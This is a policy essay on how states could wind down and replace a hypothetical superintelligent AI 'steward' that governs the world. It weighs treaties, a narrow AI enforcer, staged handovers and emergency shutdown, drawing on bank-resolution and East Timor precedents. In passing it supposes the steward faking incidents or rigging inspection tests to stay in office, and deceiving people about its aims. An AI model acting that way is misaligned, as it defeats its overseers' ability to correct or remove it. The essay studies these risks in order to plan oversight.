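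A government can be badly frightened of a rival's AI project and still not act to stop it. Suppose that destroying the rival's compute would lead to the destruction of the government's own data centres, factories and robots. The government rates that as a loss of 40, and complete defeat or extinction as a loss of 100. It thinks the rival's project has a 60 percent chance of ending in defeat or extinction. If destroying the rival's compute would cut that chance to 10 percent, the expected loss from the project falls by 50, which outweighs the loss of 40, so the action is worth taking. If the weights have already escaped and the chance would fall only to 35 percent, the expected loss falls by just 25, and the government joins the race instead.

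Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the costs would be huge and should be, because if destroying compute were cheap, governments would threaten it over tariffs. He also accepts that a government might call the others' bluff. In his example, a new American president who likes AI points to some real progress in safety and goes ahead, while other governments are worried but not enough to wreck their economies. He argues that they would have held back because the danger seemed moderate, and that the world would still have gained several calmer years. This answers only part of the objection, because it treats a government's inaction as a sign that it isn't very afraid. Davidson's point is that a terrified government may also do nothing, because it thinks the destruction would do it great harm and come too late.

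A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that radar can clearly show a nuclear attack is on its way, while the sign of a dangerous AI project might be that a panel of experts who disagree with one another thinks there could be one. The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and that a country whose economy relied less on chips could destroy everyone's compute to get ahead. One of the plan's authors replied that governments would have to handle disputes case by case, that this is still better than the present situation, and that better ideas were welcome. In the highlights that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published from the interview, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. States that had relied on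 a steward to settle their disputes would have no officials with that experience.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticisms among the constructive ones, and Kokotajlo called Davidson's alternative of holding back hardware first very reasonable. It looks even better for a world that has just lost its steward. A smaller stock of compute lengthens every response window and leaves less to destroy, so a government needs less courage to carry out its threat.

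### A stricter ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping much earlier than Plan A does. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

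The two limits reinforce each other. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper threshold, though only about a week to reach the lower one. This would slow down a gang with one illegal cluster, at least while methods stayed the same. Because methods improve, the agreement also bans research that makes AI more capable or would help people evade the monitoring. Inspectors would check for banned research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Plan A, by contrast, makes research public.

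| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rises under supervision to the level of top experts, then pauses | Stops near or below the level of 2025 |
| New chips | Encouraged, in audited data centres | Tracked and monitored |
| Research | Public, with limits on which methods companies may use | Dangerous research is illegal |
| Main penalty | Rivals destroy the compute built since the deal | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the project |
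| Intended length | About ten years, longer if necessary | Until superintelligence is safe, potentially decades |

Just after a dissolution, the stricter agreement has the advantage that violations are easier to define. Inspectors can count operations, but they might argue for weeks about whether an experiment is dangerous. The stricter agreement also keeps everyone further from an intelligence explosion, so a cheater would have to make more progress to reach one. But a ban on research is hard to enforce on people who can think and talk in private, and the states would be trying to suppress ideas that the steward's archive might contain. The limits on training would also have to account for the methods people already knew. A run of 10²⁴ operations using the archive's best techniques could produce something far more capable than any model produced by a run of that size in 2025.

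The stricter ban also faces Gan's time limit, because it tracks new chips without stopping their production, so the compute available to a cheater could keep growing. Scher and colleagues put the United States and China at the head of an executive council, which could add other members, and expect the two to bring in or suppress everyone else. In the hypothetical case, the two large states would have to bring in or suppress ten others that together hold more compute than either of them.

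### Whether rules outlast their enforcer

States might keep obeying the steward's rules out of habit and self-interest, rather than building an agreement from nothing, as much of this section assumes. The political scientist Robert Keohane made the best-known argument for this in *After Hegemony* (1984), which concerns the economic rules that the United States promoted when it dominated the world economy. He argued that such rules are easier to maintain than to create. Once they exist, they give governments information about one another, make new bargains easier to reach, and give each government a reputation to protect, so governments may keep them going after the dominant power has declined.

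States can create new institutions even as a dominant power declines. In 1974, when American dominance was already fading, wealthy oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, partly to share oil in a shortage. By Keohane's account, the agency did little to stop the scramble for oil in 1979 but helped more in 1980.

A steward's rules could be useful in the same way, especially if its monitoring network kept publishing reports. But Keohane was writing about rich countries with many common interests, most of them allied to the United States, which was still the strongest of them, whereas a dissolved steward would be gone entirely. The stakes are also higher than in trade. When a country cheats on a trade agreement, its partners lose some exports and can retaliate the next year. The prospect of retaliation sustains many such agreements, and a successful breakout to superintelligence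 might remove it permanently.

Civil wars are a closer comparison, because a side that disarms may not survive a betrayal. Barbara Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that between 1940 and 1990 only 20 percent of civil wars ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. The parties often agreed on terms, but they then had to disband their armies under a government that the other side might come to control, with no neutral police to protect them. Settlements almost always succeeded when an outside power guaranteed them, and talks usually failed without such a guarantee.

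States under a steward are in a somewhat different position because they keep separate territories, and if they have also kept their armies or nuclear weapons, they might survive a broken promise about AI. Walter's guarantors also chose which settlements to back and may have avoided hopeless ones. Still, her finding is probably the better guide to the ban on frontier AI, while Keohane's argument fits the steward's more ordinary rules on trade or shipping. A worldwide steward leaves no outside power to act as guarantor. The ten small states could partly fill that role by promising to side with whichever large state keeps its word, but they would have to stay united when a large state offered each of them a private deal.

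### Leaving a narrow AI enforcer in place

The states could also delegate enforcement to an AI. Because a frightened government might hesitate, Forethought suggests using a highly reliable AI that bombs data centres when it detects a violation, without waiting for human approval. It also raises the possibility that an AI with trustworthy goals could enforce a ban indefinitely.

Plan A itself ends with something similar. In Astral Codex Ten's version, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AIs around 2040, once they are very certain that those AIs share human goals. Presidents would still make ordinary policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

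An enforcer could be much less capable than a steward because it would only have to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, not outwit one. If chips need regular codes to keep running, it could do that by withholding the codes. It wouldn't run power grids or choose anyone's economic policy. Its main technical weakness is that anyone breaking the agreement would attack it first, perhaps with a large workforce of AIs at least as clever as the enforcer.

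The enforcer could also act on a false alarm. Even a small yearly chance that it wrongly destroys the world's data centres would add up over the decades. Requiring human approval would prevent many of those mistakes, but it would bring back the hesitation that automatic enforcement was meant to remove.

A better division is to let the enforcer stop suspicious chips for a few days on its own, and leave their destruction to humans. If the response window is seven weeks, a two-day halt uses little of it and gives inspectors time to look. A wrongful halt would be annoying but not ruinous, provided that the chips running hospitals and power stations were on a separate system. Each government would also consent more readily in advance to a pause than to the loss of its economy.

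If the enforcer runs on the steward's weights with most of the old powers removed, humans have not dissolved the steward. They still depend on its goodwill, and any fault that made them want to get rid of it remains. If the enforcer is a new and weaker system, and the twelve states can change its rules or switch it off, the steward's authority has ended and the enforcer is a tool of the successor institution.

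If nobody can overrule the body that enforces the agreement, the states have replaced one steward with another that has fewer duties. The new steward would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Most real arrangements would probably fall between these. The states might have a legal right to switch the enforcer off but know that doing so would restart the race, so every year they would have the same reasons to leave it running. Giving the enforcer only one job would at least make dissolving it less disruptive, because the states would not depend on it for services such as electricity.

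## Winding the steward down in stages

States that agree on what should replace the steward still have to manage the transition. Nobody has written a full plan for winding down a superintelligence in stages. The closest guidance comes from Finke's study of how agreements to limit AI should end, the way regulators close large banks, and the example of East Timor, which the United Nations governed for two and a half years before leaving.

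### Which function to hand over first

The steward in the invented case has to give up running essential services, enforcing agreements between states, keeping dangerous knowledge and equipment, and suppressing rival AI. It makes sense to start with the roles it can most easily take back, which puts essential services first and the suppression of rival AI last. If human operators fail to keep one state's grid running, the steward can resume control within hours and restore power, but it may never be able to undo the mistake if human inspectors miss a forbidden AI project.

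Starting with services also makes the off-switch usable again, because people who can run their own grids can remove the steward without losing electricity. They would be better off even if the wind-down stopped there.

The other two functions fit in between. Neighbours can take over policing their border while the steward is still there to stop a war. Custody has to be split up because people need the steward's help to find stray copies of its weights, but can't lock away the last copy until the steward stops running. They can destroy designs for plagues at any time.

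This order leaves the steward with its most dangerous powers until the end. That is reasonable if people trust it and want to govern themselves. If they distrust it, they will want to take away its robots first and let it keep running the hospitals. But a steward too dangerous to command robots for another few years is probably also too dangerous to run the water supply, in which case a slow wind-down is the wrong plan.

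*The Closing Window* (2026) offers a useful test for each step, which is whether governments could still restrict AI enough if they came to believe that the risks were unacceptable. Handing over a power grid easily passes this test, but letting chips scatter to unknown places fails it. The paper adds that once a catastrophically dangerous AI exists, governments have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, even on small clusters. A steward is powerful enough to be such an AI in the wrong hands, so the inspectors who follow it will have a harder job than if no steward had been built.

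### Conditions for letting go

Finke distinguishes relaxing an agreement from terminating it. The agreement in his example caps the compute used for any training run, so states can relax it by raising the cap. For a steward, the equivalent of raising the cap is narrowing its powers one at a time, and dissolution is the last step. He proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would trigger such a change, listed here in his order of importance:

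- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the danger really has fallen, even though companies with money at stake will be trying to meet it regardless.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition is met, from evidence that all of them trust.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

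None of the eight treaties he surveyed specifies when the whole agreement should end, so there is little precedent. He gave none of the main candidates good grades on every criterion.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
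| AI has caused no recent incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Society is better prepared for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause AI incidents on purpose. A steward that wanted to stay in office would have the same motive and far more opportunity. The most important condition is better preparation, both in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI's effects, but it is also the hardest to define. Finke considers asking an expert council to judge whether it has been met, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the council's decision.

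Finke therefore recommends postponing the definition. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for lifting its limits on AI, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose its limits from the first day.

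Founding the organisation early is good advice for a steward's subjects too. But letting the limits end when members disagree would be a mistake, because states that can't agree on safe conditions are the most likely to race. It would be safer to keep the steward in office until, say, nine of the twelve states accept the conditions. Finke mentions a similar variation, in which the agreement of a subset of members is enough. This would stop a single state from prolonging the stewardship forever, although conditions that both large states rejected would be of little use.

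His proposal also lets a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is meant to let members respond in time if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond just before it finished. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey had longer notice periods.

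None of this carries over well to a world whose steward has been dissolved. After a long stewardship the data centres already exist, and a large state in the invented case might complete an intelligence explosion in 34 days, so a state that felt threatened would not wait four months. Finke also says he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI. A worldwide steward leaves no outside countries, so by his reasoning the treaty that replaces the steward should have no withdrawal clause. A government that badly wants to leave may then cheat instead.

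### What states do before a known end date

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers would spend the last years before it preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would target the renewal decision. In the hypothetical case, a large state could buy chips, rehearse on small models and recruit every engineer who remembers how to train large ones, all without breaking a ban on frontier training. It would then be ready to start a frontier training run on the day the steward left, well ahead of any rival that had not prepared.

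The ban would also weaken before the steward is dissolved. If the steward punishes illegal training by cutting off a state's chip supply for five years, a state caught one year before the dissolution would lose only one year of chips, unless the successor has already promised to enforce the other four.

Keeping the date secret removes much of the incentive to prepare. Suppose being ready to race takes a state 5 units of resources a month and is worth 50 units in the month the steward leaves. If the state knows the date, it gets ready in the last month and gains 45. If it knows only that the steward has a one-in-twelve chance of leaving each month, readiness is worth about 4.2 units a month on average, less than the 5 it takes. With these numbers, no state prepares while the monthly chance stays below 10 percent.

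But a secret date would equally discourage the people who should be preparing, such as grid operators and inspectors. It would probably also leak, since many officials would have to know it, and whoever heard first would gain a head start. It is also hard to see how the public could consent to a plan without knowing its main fact.

Ending the steward only when certain conditions hold gives honest people something to work towards without telling racers when it will end. The danger is that it never ends. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted Goertzel's AI Nanny proposal on LessWrong for discussion, a commenter, Richard Kennaway, replied that temporary emergency measures tend to outlive the emergency. Britain's income tax, for example, has officially been temporary since 1842, but Parliament renews it each year when it expires.

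A wind-down can use all three methods, because its stages have different requirements. People need to know when services will be handed over so that they can train for it. The transfer of enforcement should depend on conditions. Once those conditions hold, the states could hold a monthly public lottery to decide whether the steward leaves, with a one-in-twelve chance each time. The average wait would be a year, and nobody would know in advance that a given month was the last. A random day within a fixed two-year window would work less well, because the departure would become more likely each month and be certain in the final one. The drawback of the monthly lottery is a 12 percent chance that the steward is still there after two years.

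### Living wills and bridge banks

Regulators face a smaller version of the problem when a large bank fails, because they want to close the bank without stopping the payments and loans that customers depend on. Large banks file plans for their own failure, known as living wills. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can move a failed bank's business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it runs while it looks for a buyer.

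These arrangements had a hard test in March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) withdrew over $40 billion in one day and were about to take another $100 billion the next morning. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) reports that the agency's model timeline allowed up to 18 months of growing concern, with the last 90 days for setting up the bridge bank and similar work. The agency had one day for SVB, two for Signature Bank and four for First Republic. SVB had been on the FDIC's watch list for 323 days, but the warning signs had not shown when the run would start.

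According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), SVB had filed its first living will only three months before it failed, and Signature had not filed one. SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the central bank's emergency facility in 2022, and it struggled to carry out its own emergency funding plan.

Even so, customers kept their accounts. The FDIC opened bridge banks for SVB and Signature, replaced their leaders, and sold most of Signature's business within a week and most of SVB's within two weeks. The Financial Stability Board gives some of the credit to earlier planning and exercises. But protecting deposits above the insured limit at the two banks cost an estimated $15.8 billion, and some firms were reluctant to do business with a bridge bank because they didn't know what it was.

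Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, called a bridge bank "generally a costly, undesirable outcome" in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025). He argued that customers keep leaving and the bank steadily loses value. The FDIC now prefers to sell a failed bank over a weekend and no longer requires living wills to assume a bridge bank. It also wants to test what banks can do instead of reading long plans. For instance, a list of key employees in an old plan is less useful than the ability to produce a correct one when it is needed.

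A temporary grid company would probably lose its engineers to permanent jobs in the same way, so it should be short-lived and guarantee their next posts. The weekend sale is less attractive for a steward's services. In the invented case, only the two large states are big enough to take over everyone's grids, and the other states would then depend on one of them for electricity.

The FDIC also had help that a steward's successors would lack. It was separate from the failed banks, and both it and the bridge banks could borrow from the central bank. By Hill's figures, the FDIC ended up responsible for $273 billion of these loans. Once a worldwide steward is dissolved, no larger institution would exist to lend engineers or fuel, so the states would have to set aside reserves of both while the steward is still running.

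### East Timor

The United Nations has some experience of governing a country and then leaving. East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed over a thousand people and wrecked most of the country's infrastructure. In October, the Security Council gave a UN administration full power to make laws and run the government.

The UN left East Timor in steps. It handed over government at independence in May 2002, but UN soldiers and police stayed on. The new state took full responsibility for its own policing and defence in May 2004, and the last peacekeepers withdrew a year later, leaving only a small political mission.

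In March 2006, the government dismissed nearly 600 striking soldiers, over a third of its army. By late May, soldiers and police were shooting at each other in the capital. More than 30 people died and around 150,000 fled their homes. Australian troops began landing almost as soon as the government asked for them, and a new UN mission took charge of policing again that year.

The second handover was more careful. From May 2009, the UN returned policing one district at a time, and only where the local force had met agreed standards, such as vetting its officers and having enough equipment. It returned the last units in March 2011, and the mission closed at the end of 2012 without another collapse. This is mildly encouraging for handovers made in stages and tied to conditions. But the standards don't fully explain the outcome, because the country also had much more oil money by then and its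 leaders had seen what a split between the army and the police could do.

Elections and ministries survived the first departure fairly well, but the army and the police did not, even though their handover had looked successful for two years. A quiet year after a steward gives up enforcement would therefore be weak evidence that its successor works.

East Timor could also call for help, because the UN and Australia still existed. A dissolved steward can't come back unless somebody restarts it, and by then several governments may be fighting over who gives it orders. This is a good reason to include a period in which the steward has no duties but could still resume them. East Timor's crisis came a year after the last peacekeepers left, so a standby period of a few months would be too short.

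### Handing over to another AI

Goertzel's Nanny avoids most of this trouble by handing over to a more intelligent AI instead of to humans. In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, the commenter jimrandomh pointed out that this plan contradicts the Nanny's ban on threatening technology. A more intelligent AI is such a technology, and preparing it would take research and prototypes. A Nanny that followed its orders literally would prevent its own replacement and reach the end of its 200 years with no successor.

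Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that the ban probably covers only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". On this reading, the Nanny could allow one approved project while suppressing all the others. That removes the contradiction, but someone must approve the project. If the steward does, it chooses its own successor. If humans do, they have to judge an AI more capable than the steward, which they already find hard to judge.

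The approved project would also be very dangerous. It would be the only laboratory legally training frontier AI, so its staff would have skills that everyone else had lost, and its prototypes would be worth stealing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) imagine a similar arrangement during a long ban on frontier AI. Humanity might run a single slow international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and permit a wider range of AI work as people understood AI better. They say the ban, which could last decades, should end only when there is justified confidence that development won't cause a catastrophe.

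Running the old steward beside the new one would help at first, since the old one could stop a prototype that misbehaved. This protection fades as the new AI improves, and disappears around when the new AI overtakes the old one in intelligence, which is when Goertzel's plan calls for the handover. jimrandomh also worried about the Nanny's openness to suggestions, because a machine that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones. A clever prototype, or the people building it, might persuade the Nanny to approve the transfer too soon.

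A successful transfer would leave people living under a superintelligence, and they would still have to plan the same wind-down later, for a more capable ruler.

### A dated plan for the invented case

Suppose the twelve states decide in year 10 of the stewardship to end it. They trust the steward, so they can take their time. They sign a treaty with one another that repeats their promises not to build frontier AI, and they found the council that will enforce it. The table gives one possible schedule, with invented dates. The periods overlap because training people is slow.

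| Years | Step | Condition for finishing it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–13 | Cut general-purpose compute to a tenth | Two independent counts of the chips agree | Build new data centres |
| 11–17 | Hand over the power grids | Each state has run its own grid for a full year | The steward takes a grid back the same day |
| 14–17 | Hand over border guarantees and custody of the archive | Neighbours have tested their own inspections; joint guards hold the vault | The steward resumes both, but can't restore what people have destroyed |
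| 15–18 | Run human and steward monitoring side by side | Inspectors find 60 planted projects in a row | Inspectors return to training |
| 18–20 | The council enforces the ban, with the steward in reserve | Two years without a serious failure, and nine of twelve votes | The steward resumes enforcement |
| From 20 | Monthly lottery, then shutdown | None | Only by restarting the steward's weights |

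**Reducing the overhang** starts first because it makes every later mistake less dangerous. A tenfold cut leaves each large state with three times as much compute as the whole world had at the start of the ban, instead of 30 times. At the fivefold speed-up, a state's intelligence explosion would then take about 170 days instead of 34, and Gan's response window for a 12-month lead would grow from 1.7 months to 4.8. The factories have to stop too, because at the present growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, new chips would undo the cut in two and a half years. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling the compute supply chain as one way to make a breakout take longer.

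Some of the scrapped chips would have been doing useful work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that states could keep large numbers of specialised chips that can run only a safe model built into the hardware. The grids could use such chips without adding to the overhang.

Hidden chips matter more after a cut in compute, so this step can fail badly if the count is wrong. Suppose the world now has 100 units of compute and one large state hides 2 of them. Those 2 units hardly matter while its rival has 30. If the cut leaves each state with 3 legal units, the state that cheated has 5 and its rival has 3. The states should therefore count the chips twice before scrapping any, once from the steward's records and once through their own inspectors.

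**The grids** pass to human operators in six pairs of states over six years, so that the other states can lend engineers to any that struggle. The remaining operators are out of practice, so each state should begin with a week of manual control and work up to a season. The last pair takes over during year 16 and finishes its trial year in year 17. Engineers should physically disconnect the steward from each grid during the trial, or nobody will know whether it is still helping. The most likely failure is political, since voters may decide after one winter of blackouts that they preferred the steward.

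**Border guarantees and custody** partly involve replacing the steward's promises with inspectors and penalties that neighbours can use against each other. The steward also leads the search for stray copies of its weights. Joint teams destroy the designs for plagues, an irreversible step that few people would want to undo.

**Parallel monitoring** shows whether human inspectors can find what the steward finds. Teams from rival states set up mock AI projects and try to hide them. Inspectors who miss one project in twenty would find 60 in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so 60 successes are good evidence that they miss fewer. The steward shouldn't design these tests, because it could make them too hard if it wanted to stay or too easy if it wanted to please. Mock projects still differ from real ones run by a frightened government with something to lose. The states also need a rule for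 cases where the steward reports a violation but the inspectors find nothing. Halting work at the suspected site for a few days would probably be enough.

**Enforcement** passes to the council last. For two years, the council responds to any violation, and the steward steps in only if the council hasn't acted within two weeks. Without that delay, the council would learn to wait for the steward. Two weeks is a small part of a 170-day explosion but a large part of a 34-day one, so this rule depends on the earlier cut in compute to slow any explosion. The trial can also succeed only because states know that the steward is still there, and no test can rule this out while it remains in reserve.

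The lottery then begins, and no step after the shutdown is easy to reverse. Governments will want to postpone the shutdown, but the steward could go wrong in any extra year it runs, so they should name a task for which they need the extra time.

Keeping twelve governments to a ten-year schedule would be hard. Barnett and Scher ask how an AI ban could survive changes in domestic politics, and want it to be stronger than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left three years later under a new president. The early steps would be useful even if a later government abandoned the rest, which is another reason to start with the grids. Cancelling the wind-down just after the compute cut would also do no great harm. A government that withdrew during the council's trial could start a race, but the steward would still be there to stop it.

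### If the steward has to go tonight

Winding the steward down in stages assumes that people will trust it for another decade. If they discover that it is deceiving them, they may have only hours to act, but they should still consider whether they need to remove it from every role. A steward that has been misallocating medicine could lose control of the hospitals while it continues to guard against rival AI. If it has been lying about its aims, it can't keep any role, because nobody could rely on its help with the handover either.

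The harm from the shutdown depends mostly on how far the wind-down has progressed. In year 19, the states would lose only their reserve enforcer, since people already run the grids and inspect the data centres. In year 12, at most a few states could keep their own power on, and much of the overhang would remain. Before year 10, there would be no preparation. The early stages are therefore worth carrying out even if people never intend to dissolve their steward, much as banks write living wills without planning to fail.

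If nothing has been prepared, the most urgent job after keeping power and water running is to keep the world's data centres idle. If chips need regular codes to run, the states could let the codes lapse everywhere except at hospitals and power stations, and restart the rest together. This fails if the steward controls the codes and refuses to hand them over. The states could instead send mixed teams to disconnect the large data centres by hand, but this is slower. At the fivefold speed-up, the teams would have about a month before a large state could finish an intelligence explosion, and less if its engineers had prepared.

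The states would also have to guard every known copy of the weights, with soldiers from several countries at each site. They couldn't search properly for unknown copies, because the steward's own list of copies would be worthless.

The sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary in 2023 suggests that rehearsing general procedures can partly make up for the lack of a specific plan. Late on Friday 10 March, the Bank of England announced that it would put the subsidiary into insolvency unless something changed. The announcement attracted buyers, and HSBC bought the subsidiary for £1 on Monday. The Financial Stability Board says officials arranged the sale in under 72 hours, with little planning for that particular bank, because they had rehearsed their general procedures and worked on several outcomes at once.

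Switzerland had the opposite experience that month. Its regulators had a detailed plan for closing and recapitalising Credit Suisse, and foreign regulators were ready to support it. But the Swiss authorities doubted that the plan would restore confidence, so they arranged for a larger bank, UBS, to buy Credit Suisse. After a steward is dissolved, frightened governments may likewise put aside a careful plan and turn to the strongest party available, which would be a large state with engineers to spare. If that state ran everyone's electricity for six months, other states could find it very hard to refuse its other demands. The small states should settle the terms of such help beforehand. The help should cover only electricity, and the helper should admit their inspectors to its data centres before it works on any foreign grid.
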